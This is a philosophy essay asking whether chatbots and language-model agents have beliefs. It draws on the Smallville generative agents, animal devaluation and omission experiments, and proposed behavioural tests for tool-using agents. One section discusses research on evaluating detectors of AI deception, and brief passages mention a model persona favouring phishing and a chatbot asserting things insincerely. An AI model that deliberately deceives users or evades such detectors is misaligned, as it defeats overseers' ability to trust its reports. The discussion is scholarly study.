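In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to two common arguments that a chatbot's words are not evidence of a mind. They think coherent conversation is a good reason to attribute a mind unless something defeats that reason, and they quote an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who had exchanged letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime would not need to meet him to infer that he had a mind. If a machine could write the same letters, Harnad says, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just for being a machine.

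Grzankowski and colleagues reject the argument that a model that solves a problem but fails at a slight variation probably didn't understand the original. They point out that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the question should say Noah. Some failures also have little to do with reasoning. A chatbot may miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. They compare this to a perceptual limitation.

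The other argument is that a model's training or mechanism already explains everything it says, so there is no need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that an explanation in terms of beliefs may also be true. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and a model might learn arithmetic to do it. They also object that "it predicts the next token" is consistent with any output, so it can't be used to predict which problems the model will solve. They accept that training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why a model describes experiences of its own. But they think belief is less demanding than conscious experience, and that a model could have a lean kind of belief if it had internal states with the right content and causal role.

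These replies succeed against the view that the way language models are made rules out belief. The positive case depends more on the pen-pal, but the letters alone don't fully support the inference to a mind. It also draws on the fact that, until recently, everyone who wrote such letters also did things like look for lost keys and go home when it rained. Harnad is right that the pen-pal's body is irrelevant in itself, but the reader was relying on a connection between writing and the rest of what a writer does. And if belief requires the right causal role, part of that role is to combine with desires to produce action. So even on the lean account of belief, whether a chatbot has beliefs depends partly on what it does.

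### Whether an utterance is an action

An obvious reply is that speaking is itself an action. Cappelen and Dever count answering a question as an act. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text offers enough choices to count as a full range of actions, and they see no reason why a human who lived entirely through text should lack beliefs and desires.

They also cite an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. ChatGPT running GPT-3 tended to make higher offers when it had already played the responder. ChatGPT running GPT-4 asked for less as the responder when it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory in dealing with other players.

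Utterances can be actions, and some of them are evidence of belief in the same way as a dog's barking. When a person calls out "Bring another pot", her request makes sense if she thinks the first pot is full and wants more water, even though she hasn't said that it is full. Similarly, a player who offers half the money in the Ultimatum Game makes a sensible choice if she expects a low offer to fail, even though she hasn't said anything about the other player. An experimenter could separate belief from desire within the chat by changing the players' payoffs while keeping the information about the opponent the same.

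Asserting "The pot is full" is an action, but it shows that the speaker believes the pot is full only if she wants to tell the truth. We usually assume that people do, because we know roughly what they want and what they would gain by lying. We make the same assumption about an imagined human who can act only by writing text, because we picture someone with ordinary human wants. With a chatbot, an observer would have to establish, among other things, that it wants to tell the truth.

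So the reply succeeds for requests, offers and moves in a game, but these are a small part of what chatbots produce. Few of their consequences reach the chatbot. If it asks for another pot, it receives only what the user types next.

### Two assertions and no act

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) encountered this problem in practical work, as they report in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A deception detector would detect when an AI system is deliberately trying to cause a false belief. To test one, researchers need examples in which they already know that the system was deceiving someone, so they need to know what the system believed.

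Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two lets an observer make a reasonable guess at the third. With animals, the observer sees the actions and can be fairly sure of the desires, since most animals want food, safety and mates. With language models, nobody knows what desires to attribute, if any. Training selects models for reducing prediction error, but they may not desire to do so, just as animals don't think about passing on their genes even though evolution selects them for it.

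In conversation there is also no firm distinction between acting and talking. The best evidence that someone is lying is an action that contradicts what he says, as when a man who claims not to know where the money is goes straight to the right drawer. It is easy to get a chatbot to assert something in one conversation and deny it in another, but then the observer has only two conflicting assertions, with no separate action to show which one the chatbot believes. The difference between the two prompts may also have changed what the model believes, led it to play a part, or given it a reason to mislead. Smith and colleagues find these cases hard to tell apart.

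Defenders of chatbot belief also disagree about such contradictions. Cappelen and Dever offer a rough model on which ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it. If that inclination were always enough for belief, a chatbot could never say what it didn't believe, and one that contradicted itself would have contradictory beliefs, or different beliefs in different conversations. But on Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion about pleasing the user, the contradictions show that it is sometimes insincere. Requests and offers could provide some evidence for either side. If a chatbot says that the pot is full but repeatedly asks people to fill it, the requests count against the statement. Smith and colleagues suggest studying coding agents and other systems that take more tangible actions, but warn that it can be just as hard to tell why those systems behave as they do.

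### What the animal case shows about action

It is tempting to settle the matter by appeal to animals. A dog earns its beliefs by what it does, a chatbot does almost nothing, and so a chatbot has no beliefs. The argument runs:

- If something acts flexibly enough, in the right ways, it has beliefs.
- A chatbot doesn't act in those ways.
- So a chatbot has no beliefs.

Suppose that anything that acts in a certain way has beliefs, and that a model that only produces text doesn't act in that way. It doesn't follow that the model has no beliefs. The first premise makes that kind of action sufficient for belief, and the conclusion would follow only if it were also necessary. Studies of animals can show that belief doesn't require speech, because animals don't speak, but they can't show whether belief requires action, because every animal studied acts.

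The same mistake is possible when action is only evidence of belief and doesn't guarantee it. Let B mean that a thing has a certain belief and A that it acts in a way that reveals the belief. When an observer sees no such action, her odds on the belief should change as follows:

P(B | not A) / P(not B | not A) = [P(not A | B) / P(not A | not B)] × [P(B) / P(not B)]

Suppose a hungry dog ignores a full bowl in front of it. A dog that knew about the food would probably have eaten it, so the first fraction on the right is well below 1 and the observer should lower her odds that the dog knows. But a chatbot with no means of acting will fail to act whether or not it has the belief, so both probabilities in that fraction are 1 and its inaction shouldn't change her odds.

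A completely paralysed woman can still believe that the doctor has come into the room, so having no means of acting doesn't by itself rule out belief. A more plausible requirement, implied by Stalnaker's definition, is a disposition to act. The woman meets it, since she would turn her head if she could. It is less clear whether a chatbot does. If engineers connect the same model to a tool, it may start to use it, and one could say either that it was always disposed to do so or that the engineers have given it a new disposition. Unlike the chatbot, the woman also had a life of acting before she lost the ability. Shanahan's argument doesn't establish a strict requirement either, because he treats the use of the word "belief" as a matter of more or less caution.

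Davidson's strict requirement for belief was language, not action, so on his view dogs have no beliefs. It doesn't follow that chatbots have them, because language could be necessary for belief without being sufficient. A chatbot also may not have language in his sense. Davidson thought that speakers get the idea of objective truth by responding to the same objects as well as to each other, and when a user and a text-only chatbot discuss a pot, only the user can see it. Someone who accepted his criteria could therefore consistently deny beliefs to both the dog and the chatbot.

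## What tools, memory and planning add to a language model

Someone who doubts that a chatbot has beliefs might still think that a larger system built around the same model could have them. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that once engineers add a memory, goals and a planning procedure to a language model, the whole system has beliefs and desires on almost every leading theory of what those are. They find it unclear whether a language model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

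Their argument starts from the agent's design. Researchers who study rats have to infer what a rat has stored from what it does, but the engineers of some language-model agents can read the agent's memory directly, because it consists of English sentences. If those sentences are the agent's beliefs, it is much easier to find out what the agent believes than what an animal believes.

### The agents of Smallville

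Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generative Agents*. Each of its twenty-five characters starts as a paragraph of description, which a program splits into separate memories. John Lin's memories, for example, include that he keeps the pharmacy and that he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program then adds sentences about what the character does and what happens nearby, such as "The refrigerator is empty," to the character's "memory stream". The program uses GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, to determine what a character does next.

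The stream soon becomes too long for the model's context window, so the program scores every memory and passes on only those with the highest scores:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by half a percent for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory, so after a day it is 0.995²⁴, or about 89% of what it was. The model rates importance from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how similar the memory's text is to the current situation. The program rescales each number to between 0 and 1, then adds them. Suppose John meets Sam in the park. His memory that Sam is running for mayor might score 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.2, and his memory of brushing his teeth that morning might score 1.0 + 0.0 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the model would receive the first and probably not the second.

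Two or three times a day, the program asks the model for general conclusions, such as that a student named Klaus is dedicated to his research, and adds them to the stream. It also asks for a plan for the day and breaks it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When Park and colleagues left out planning and asked the model only what Klaus should do at a given moment, he ate lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00.

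In one simulation, the researchers gave Isabella, who works at a cafe, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited people she met, decorated the cafe and got a friend to help. After two simulated days, twelve other characters knew about the party, and the researchers checked the memory streams to make sure none had made it up. Five of the twelve came.

### From stored sentences to beliefs

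Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that, for such an agent, to believe something is to have a sentence stating it in the memory stream, and to desire something is to have a sentence there giving it as a goal. They then go through the theories.

Isabella's invitations fit Stalnaker's definition of belief as a disposition to act, because they would help make the party a success if her information about the cafe and her neighbours was right. An interpretationist would notice that little connects her many conversations that day except the goal of a party. For representationalism, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions from Fodor: beliefs must be capable of being true or false, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. English sentences can be true or false, and those the program retrieves affect what a character does,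 roughly as everyday psychology would predict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have a language of thought, and that it is English.

Two theories are less favourable to the view that agents have beliefs. Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise, among the dispositions that make up belief, so on his account an agent without experiences would be at most a borderline believer. According to psychofunctionalism, a belief is whatever state plays the role that belief plays in human psychology, as science describes it. Isabella's memory is a list of sentences that a program ranks by adding three scores. It probably doesn't work much like human memory, so a psychofunctionalist may say that Isabella has no beliefs.

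Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention the common complaint that psychofunctionalism is chauvinistic. The complaint is more pressing when the theory is applied to animals, because the more closely it requires a mind to match human psychology, the fewer animals will count as having beliefs. A psychofunctionalist could accept a looser match, but then the language agent Isabella might also count as having beliefs.

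### Whether a stored sentence is decoupled

Calling a file "beliefs" doesn't make its contents beliefs, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it does. They compare their characters to animated Disney characters and say that describing the characters as acting is shorthand that doesn't imply genuine agency. The sentences in the stream are more plausibly beliefs if they are decoupled, so that they can be used for many different actions.

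To some extent they are. The sentence about the party could lead a character to invite a friend, hang decorations, change plans or answer a question. Its effect also seems to have depended on the character's goals. Rajiv, a painter, told the researchers he was too busy with an upcoming show to make plans for Valentine's Day. Four other guests said they were interested but didn't plan to go when the day came. They may have had other priorities, or the program may have failed to retrieve the invitation when planning their day. An experimenter could find out which by putting the invitation directly into the request for a plan and seeing whether they went.

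Retrieval sometimes failed. When the researchers asked a character named Tom about the party, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at it. The program had found one memory and missed another. People forget things too, so this doesn't show that Tom has no beliefs. But when a stored sentence doesn't reach the model, it has no effect on what Tom does, so it isn't playing the role of a belief on that occasion.

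A more serious problem is that even the sentences that reach the model don't settle what a character takes to be true. Smallville's college dorm had a bathroom for one person, but some characters went in while someone else was using it, because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people. The label "dorm bathroom" was accurate, but Park and colleagues suggest changing it to "one-person bathroom". Another character, Yuriko, told the researchers that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*. In both cases the misleading information came from the model's training.

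It therefore seems wrong to identify an agent's beliefs with the sentences in its memory. If a forgetful man reads "dentist at ten" on a card, he gets there because he understands the card and knows things it leaves out, such as where the dentist is. If Isabella has beliefs, they also depend on how the model interprets the sentences it receives. A representationalist would have to look inside the model as well, so being able to read an agent's memory gives researchers less of an advantage over those who study rats than it first appears.

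Park and colleagues tested what each part of the design contributed. A hundred people ranked answers to interview questions by how believable they were for a given character. The full system scored 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflections, 25.6 without reflections or plans, and 21.2 without any memory. Human workers who wrote answers in character scored 23.0. Memory and planning made the answers more convincing, but this is weak evidence of belief because the judges were rating what characters said.

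Changing an agent's surroundings was a better test. When a user set Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and made breakfast again. She responded to the new information, but almost any story about a burning breakfast would continue the same way.

### How newer agents differ

In Smallville, the program determined when the agents remembered, reflected and planned. In agents of 2025 and 2026, like the one that repaired the sales report, the model usually does more of this itself. It plans in its written reasoning, and if the harness lets it keep notes, its output determines what they contain. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to train many of these models to complete tasks, whereas nobody had trained GPT-3.5 to complete tasks in Smallville.

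The environment is probably the most important difference for the question of belief. When a Smallville character used an object, the program prompted the language model for the object's new state. If Isabella made espresso, the model changed the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". The model therefore supplied both the action and part of the world's response, so a mistaken assumption about coffee machines could become true in Smallville. When a newer agent runs a command on a computer, the computer returns the actual result, whatever the model predicted. The agent can be wrong about its surroundings and receive evidence of the error, which allows much better tests of what it has stored.

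### Objections to calling them agents

If a system doesn't act at all, its behaviour can't be action-based evidence of anything. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents are not agents in the normal sense. (This is Michael Timothy Bennett, not the philosopher Jonathan Bennett.) They think that an agent must be something an observer can pick out and recognise again, and that it must stay reasonably consistent. Four features of language models get in the way:

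- They are stateless, which means that they keep nothing from one query to the next unless someone puts it back into the prompt.
- They are random to some degree, so the same prompt can produce different outputs.
- They are sensitive to small changes of wording.
- Everything reaches them as text or other tokens, which may leave out something important about the environment.

Adding a memory doesn't solve this, they argue, because memory is "just another form of context" and leaves the model itself unchanged. Two agents can run on the same model with overlapping memories, and an agent can swap its memory for a different one, so it is hard to say where one agent ends and another begins.

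Statelessness seems the least worrying of the four. An agent can remember even if the model inside it doesn't, just as a computer keeps the files on its disk when the power goes off, although its processor keeps nothing. Instability is a better objection, because an observer can't use a belief to predict what an agent will do if a trivial change of wording would make it do something else. Perrier and Bennett accept that how often this happens is an empirical matter, and most of the studies they cite date from 2024 or earlier. They also acknowledge that people and companies vary without ceasing to be agents, but argue that a person persists however anyone describes her, whereas a new description in the prompt can change a language-model agent.

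Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, start from theories that tie the mind to a living body. They argue that a language model, which they call a "library-that-talks", fails three conditions for autonomous agency, the third only in part. Unlike an animal's body, it isn't produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. It doesn't generate its own goals. And it doesn't fully start and sustain its own interactions with the environment.

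These conditions fit a model better than they fit an agent at work. While the agent repairs the sales report, its actions fill the context window with results that change what it does next. Once a person has started it, it also works through many steps on its own. The point about goals is harder to answer. The agent is trying to fix the report only because the user asked. Employees also work towards goals that others give them, but they have their own reasons for doing so. A rat that finds no food will starve, while nothing comparable happens to the agent if the report stays blank.

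This may show that agents aren't autonomous, but it doesn't show that they lack beliefs. Belief has to guide action together with a desire, but the desire may not have to originate with the agent. Isabella's example suggests a different worry, that the goal in an agent's memory may not control what it does. Other characters proposed that her party include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she rarely said no. Eventually she told the researchers that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training had made it too cooperative.

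Some researchers have looked for desires inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, cite a chapter in which Butlin argues that language models can form something like desires. They also describe an experiment they ran with Oscar Gilg and others, which found an internal signal of how much a model favours a task. In the ordinary assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an "evil" character, the signal became strong for phishing. The signal ranks tasks, so it resembles a desire more than a sentence in a file does. To be a desire, it would also have to combine with information about the situation to produce action.

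### Characters and puppets

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that their argument might imply that characters in a novel have beliefs. A novelist could give her characters detailed beliefs and desires and reason carefully about what each would do next, so that the characters behaved just as believers do. To avoid this implication, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the characters to marionettes, whose every movement is explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that a thing has beliefs of its own only if its behaviour can be explained without mentioning anyone else's thoughts about that behaviour.

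Smallville is uncomfortably similar to the novel. At one point the program gives GPT-3.5 a description of John Lin, adds that John has seen his son Eddy taking a walk, and asks whether and how John should react. If GPT-3.5 has beliefs about what John would do, then the model is controlling John, and the beliefs behind his actions are the model's rather than his. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can avoid this conclusion by denying that the model has such beliefs. But anyone who accepts Cappelen and Dever's case for chatbot belief can't easily do the same.

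The problem may also apply to newer agents, even though their harnesses usually give the model a task directly and don't ask what some character would do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone who uses an AI assistant is interacting with something roughly like a character in a story that the model generates. If the agent has beliefs, they might then belong to the character or to the model.

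### Which thing would have the belief

Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for what has an agent's beliefs. The trained model is a poor candidate, since only an instance could learn that the sales file had a new name. The model also behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires would predict its behavior well. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

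An instance is more promising, but the philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which he considers too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores numerical vectors for each token it processes and draws on them in later steps. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier tokens.

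The number alone doesn't show that anything like a belief passes through them. In a better example, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to complete a rhyme about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it. Claude's line ended in "rabbit", and the researchers found an internal signal for that word before Claude had started the line, so something not yet in the transcript was guiding the output. Still, when a conversation moves to another server, that server usually rebuilds almost the same vectors from the transcript. So Birch is right that the transcript and weights determine nearly everything, but it doesn't follow that they preserve too little.

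They preserve less when a company switches to a different model in the middle of a conversation. David Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing, which he calls a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin disagree. They would count two minds, one after the other, because the new model can't use the old one's vectors. If the switch came halfway through Claude's line, the new model might well finish it with "habit".

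Agents with memories outside the context window make the choice harder. In Smallville the program called the model many times, each time with a different selection of memories, so no single instance lasted long enough to organise a party. If Isabella believed that there would be a party, the believer was the whole system of program, model and memory stream, which is more like a thread than an instance. A modern agent on a long job may fall between the two. Suppose that one instance discovers that a supplier has renamed a file and writes this in a note. A later instance reads the note and opens the right file. Without the note, it would have had to discover the change again. Information found by one instance has guided the action of another, so it makes sense to credit the whole agent with the belief.

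Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates for what a mind might be, both based on personas, which are stable characters that a model can return to. A mind might be the part of an instance during which one persona is active. Or it might be the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, so that every conversation with that persona involves the same mind. They tested how a persona persists in Qwen 3 32B, after a long conversation had led the model to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". When they altered the stored vectors for the model's earlier replies but left the text unchanged, it called itself a language model in all ten trials. This small, preliminary experiment on one model suggests that a persona is more than a style that the model picks up afresh from the transcript.

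Whether a model's beliefs change with its persona depends partly on whether what it represents as true changes too. Beckmann and Butlin cite one study in which an internal signal for truth varied with the persona, and another in which a model that played historical figures on request kept largely the same representations of what is true. A model can apparently talk like Charles Darwin without representing the world as Darwin did, but a deeper change of persona may affect what it represents as true.

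If every conversation with a persona involves the same mind, that mind can easily contradict itself. One user might tell it that an event has happened, and another might give it equally good evidence that the event hasn't. Beckmann and Butlin think the single-mind view can allow for such contradictions. They compare the two conversations to branches of one mind, and think that branches can hold different beliefs much as a person can at different times.

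As *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit et al., 2026) argues, an AI's identity can coherently have its boundary around the instance, the model or the persona. Someone who uses actions as evidence of belief has less freedom to choose the boundary, because the believer has to include whatever carried the information from the observation to the action. That was a single instance for the sales report, but it included the note for the supplier's file. The general knowledge that led Smallville's characters into an occupied bathroom was in the weights, so every instance of the model had it. Instances can differ in what they have learned since training, and researchers can measure how much. If one instance has read that a file is in the archive and another has read that someone deleted it, the first may search the archive while the second asks for a new copy. An observer who treated them as one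 believer would see a contradiction, although each instance acts sensibly on the information it has.

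## Testing whether an action rests on a belief about its outcome

A rat presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. After a few sessions the rat presses steadily. It may press because it wants the food and believes that pressing produces it. Or the pellets may have strengthened a tendency to press whenever it sees the lever, so that it presses without expecting anything. Or the lever may have become a sign of food, so that the rat approaches and paws at it without believing that pawing makes any difference.

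In 1990 the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson proposed how to rule out these alternatives, and they restate the proposal in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They hold that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if we have experimental evidence that the action comes from the two interacting rationally. The action must depend on a belief that it causes the outcome (the belief condition) and on a desire for that outcome (the desire condition).

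The rat can act rationally without thinking about its reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, distinguishes between doing something because it is in fact a reasonable way to get what one wants and doing it because one takes it to be reasonable. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether she hopes to reach it in time or hopes the driver will see her and wait, but her running still has a purpose. Butterfill thinks infants, dogs and rats act with a purpose in this way, though none of them shows any sign of reflecting on reasons.

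### Making the food worthless

Experimenters check the desire condition with a devaluation test, in which they make an outcome unattractive and then see whether the action that produced it declines. With rats, the test has three stages.

1. Training. The rat learns to press the lever for pellets.
2. Devaluation. With no lever present, the rat eats some of the same pellets, and the experimenter then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. It soon refuses the pellets. Rats in a control group get the same pellets and the same injections, but on different days, so they go on liking the food.
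3. Test. Both groups return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The experimenter withholds the food during the test so that the rat can't learn from the test itself. If the rat pressed, ate a pellet and felt disgusted, the experience might weaken even a mere tendency to press. Without pellets, the rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now nasty.

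Suppose the control rats press an average of 100 times before giving up in the test, and the rats with the devalued food press 40 times. Both groups would slow down anyway because no food comes, so the evidence is the difference of 60 presses. If both groups pressed about 100 times, the second group would be working for food it would refuse to eat.

Rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, according to *Predictive representations* (2024), which reviews this research from a 1981 study by Adams and Dickinson onwards. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of the neuroscience of decisions, likewise reports that extensively trained animals often continue an action after its reward has lost its value.

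The overtrained rat presses the lever out of habit, much as a man might drive to his old office on a morning when he meant to go to the new one. An observer who saw only the training sessions could not tell the two rats apart, and the one with the habit might well press faster and more reliably. So neither skill nor persistence shows that a belief guides an action. The question "Do rats act on beliefs?" is also too coarse, because the same kind of rat can press the same lever for a reason in its first week and out of habit later. The amount of training isn't the only influence. *Predictive representations* lists complex tasks among the conditions that keep behaviour sensitive to the outcome, and damage to the prefrontal cortex among those that make it habitual.

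### What a rat might have stored

Researchers often describe the difference in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning. A habitual system stores one number for each action, based on the rewards that followed it in the past. A goal-directed system stores what the action leads to, and works out the action's value when it needs to:

value of pressing = P(food | press) × value of food

Suppose pressing brings food with probability 0.9 and the food is worth 10 to the rat. Both systems value pressing at 9. If the rat then falls ill and the food becomes worth −5 to it, the goal-directed system values pressing at 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, and the rat stops. The habitual system still has its stored value of 9, which will change only if the rat presses and gets the food.

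*Predictive representations* points out that an intermediate system would also pass the test. This system uses what researchers call a successor representation. For each action *a* it keeps a running estimate, M(a, s), of how often each situation *s* tends to follow, counting distant situations for less than near ones. The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σₛ M(a, s) × R(s)

where R(s) is the current reward in situation s. When food loses its value, R changes and the value of pressing changes with it, so a rat with such a system would stop pressing.

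The two systems lead to different choices when the rewards stay the same but the routes to them change. Suppose that a left lever opens a corridor leading to chocolate, and a right lever opens one leading to plain food. The experimenter swaps the far ends of the corridors, then puts the rat directly into each corridor so that it can learn about the swap. When the rat returns to the levers, it should press the right lever if it works out where each one now leads. A rat with a successor representation will press the left lever, because its estimate for that lever predates the swap. The early devaluation studies changed only the rewards, so they couldn't distinguish the two systems.

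The early studies are still some evidence of belief. A stored estimate that food follows pressing, together with how much the rat currently wants food, is much like an instrumental belief and a desire. But the estimate combines poorly with other things the rat has learned, and in that respect it is less like a belief.

### Changing what the action does

A rat that passes the devaluation test may still not believe that pressing the lever causes food. If it paws at the lever only because the lever has become a sign of food, it will also lose interest in the lever once the food disgusts it. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) describe a study in which Polack, McConnell and Miller found that rats' responding changed with the devaluation of the outcome, and assumed that such changes indicate causal knowledge. That assumption seems too quick. The rats evidently expected the food, but to find out whether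 they believed their own action produced it, an experimenter has to alter the instrumental contingency, the causal dependence of the outcome on the action.

A common measure of the contingency is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 90% of the minutes in which it presses and in none of the others, so that ΔP = 0.9. The experimenter then also delivers free pellets in 90% of the minutes in which it doesn't press. Pressing is followed by food as often as before, but ΔP has fallen to 0. If the rat pressed because it believed that pressing made food more likely, it should now press less. It might also press less because it is full or busy at the food tray, so the experiment needs careful controls.

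An omission schedule is a stricter test, because the action now prevents the outcome and ΔP is negative. Wayne Hershberger set up something like this for chicks. When a chick walked towards its food bowl, the bowl moved away faster than the chick could follow, and when the chick walked away, the bowl caught up with it, so the chick had to walk away from the food to eat. If the chicks approached the bowl because they believed this would get them to it, they should eventually have stopped. They kept approaching, and got the food about 30% of the time.

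Heyes and Dickinson concluded that the chicks' approach to the food did not come from a belief about what approaching would do. Chicks may still have beliefs of that kind. Walking towards food works almost everywhere outside Hershberger's apparatus, so a chick could easily have a built-in tendency to do it.

### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff replied that no experiment of this kind can settle whether an action rests on a belief. An experimenter who expects a change in behaviour and doesn't see one can always conclude that some background assumption was wrong. They also thought the tests took too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

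Heyes and Dickinson agree that no single test is decisive, and they describe a case in which their own test would mislead. An experimenter trains hungry rats to work for sugar solution, then makes them thirsty instead, expecting them to want the solution more than dry food pellets. Their behaviour doesn't change, so he concludes that no desire was involved. But Dickinson and Dawson found that the switch does affect rats if they have previously consumed both the solution and the pellets while thirsty. Until then, apparently, rats haven't learned how much they value either one when thirsty, so the experimenter was wrong to assume that he had changed their desires.

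But Heyes and Dickinson think the greater danger is explaining behaviour by beliefs too readily. People do this even for sunflowers that turn to the sun and mimosa leaves that fold when touched. Heyes and Dickinson argue that such an explanation can't be taken literally for any creature unless someone can specify when it is unacceptable.

Allen and Bekoff also suggested that getting food on 30% of occasions was perhaps enough to maintain the chicks' belief that approaching brings food. Heyes and Dickinson answer with the record of a pigeon on an omission schedule. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenter then cancelled the food on any trial in which it pecked. The pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing, until the signal no longer predicted food and the pecking died out. Once it stopped pecking, food followed the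 signal again, and it went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

This is hard to reconcile with a belief that pecking brings food. On Allen and Bekoff's account, occasional success after pecking should keep the pecking going, but the pigeon resumed pecking because food arrived when it *hadn't* pecked. An animal learning about the effects of its own actions would instead have learned not to peck. The record comes from one bird, though, and it is an inference that Hershberger's chicks were doing the same thing.

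The pigeon may still have believed that the signal meant food. Allen and Bekoff's most interesting objection is that a belief can cause behaviour without any reasoning about means and ends, so an action could fail both tests and still be a sign of some belief. Heyes and Dickinson accept this, but ask how anyone could tell such behaviour apart from behaviour caused by a state that represents nothing. Evolution can produce behaviour that looks rational in normal conditions whatever goes on inside the animal, so showing that the behaviour suits the animal's surroundings isn't enough. An experimenter has to create abnormal conditions, in which the usual connections between actions and outcomes no longer hold.

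Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, observes that early chemists sorted samples of gold by density, colour and hardness, but would have been wrong to define gold by those properties before they had compared many samples and knew about atomic structure. He thinks researchers should likewise compare many animals and machines before settling what it takes to have states that are about something. On this view, the two conditions can be useful without being a definition. An action that meets both is strong evidence of an instrumental belief. Failing them is evidence against explaining that action by such a belief, but weaker evidence that the creature has no beliefs at all.

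### A command that fetches a report

An agent that runs a command and reads the resulting report resembles the rat at its lever. It may run the command because it has registered that the command fetches the report and that the report serves its goal, or because such commands usually come next at that point in a transcript. Both tests are fairly easy to adapt to agents of this kind.

Suppose an agent prepares a daily briefing and can run one of two commands each day, "kestrel" or "walnut". Kestrel fetches a sales report and walnut fetches a stock report, and the briefing is equally good with either. The names are meaningless because a command called "get-sales-report" would leave the agent nothing to learn. The experimenter also leaves the commands' descriptions blank, because descriptions can influence the choice. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) cites work by Faghih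 and colleagues in which editing the descriptions of two tools with identical arguments shifted which one a model selected. The agent then spends twenty simulated days finding out what each command does.

She then saves the session and makes copies of it, which nobody can do with a rat. In half the copies, a sales report appears in a shared folder, and the agent checks it and finds last year's figures with the dates changed. In the other half, the same thing happens with the stock report. No copy runs either command during this stage. In the test, every copy chooses a command again, and the harness only confirms that it received the request, so no copy learns anything new from the result.

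Suppose there are 100 copies of each kind. If 15 of those with the bad sales report run kestrel, and 85 of those with the bad stock report do, the agent is using what it has learned about the commands to act on what it has learned about the reports. If about 50 of each do, the agent either ignores the reports when choosing or hasn't concluded that the bad one is worthless. The experimenter could find out which by asking each copy to write a briefing from both reports and seeing which figures it leaves out. This guards against the mistake about the thirsty rats. She should also repeat the experiment with new names and reports, because all 200 copies come from a single session.

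To test the belief condition, she changes what kestrel does. During training, the sales report arrives on 95% of the days when the agent runs kestrel and on none of the others. She then has it arrive in the folder on 95% of days whether or not the agent runs kestrel, so ΔP falls from 0.95 to 0. An agent that ran kestrel in order to get the report should stop, provided that running it uses up something, such as part of a fixed budget. If running it uses up nothing, the agent might sensibly continue just in case. In the omission version, running kestrel cancels that day's delivery. An agent that stops, receives the report and then tries kestrel once more may be checking whether the command works again. One that repeats this cycle ten times is like the pigeon, which keeps acting even though its action prevents the outcome.

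The experimenter can also look for habits. *The cognitive companion* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that get stuck, explains that models assign increasing probability to tokens they have recently generated, which can lock them into loops. An agent with 200 uses of kestrel in its context window might therefore keep running it after the sales report had become worthless, while an agent with only five would stop. This would resemble the overtrained rat, although the repetition would be in the text and not in anything like a brain. A closer parallel would be to reward a model many thousands of times for running kestrel in reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, and then devalue the report in a new session.

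### Telling the agent that the outcome has changed

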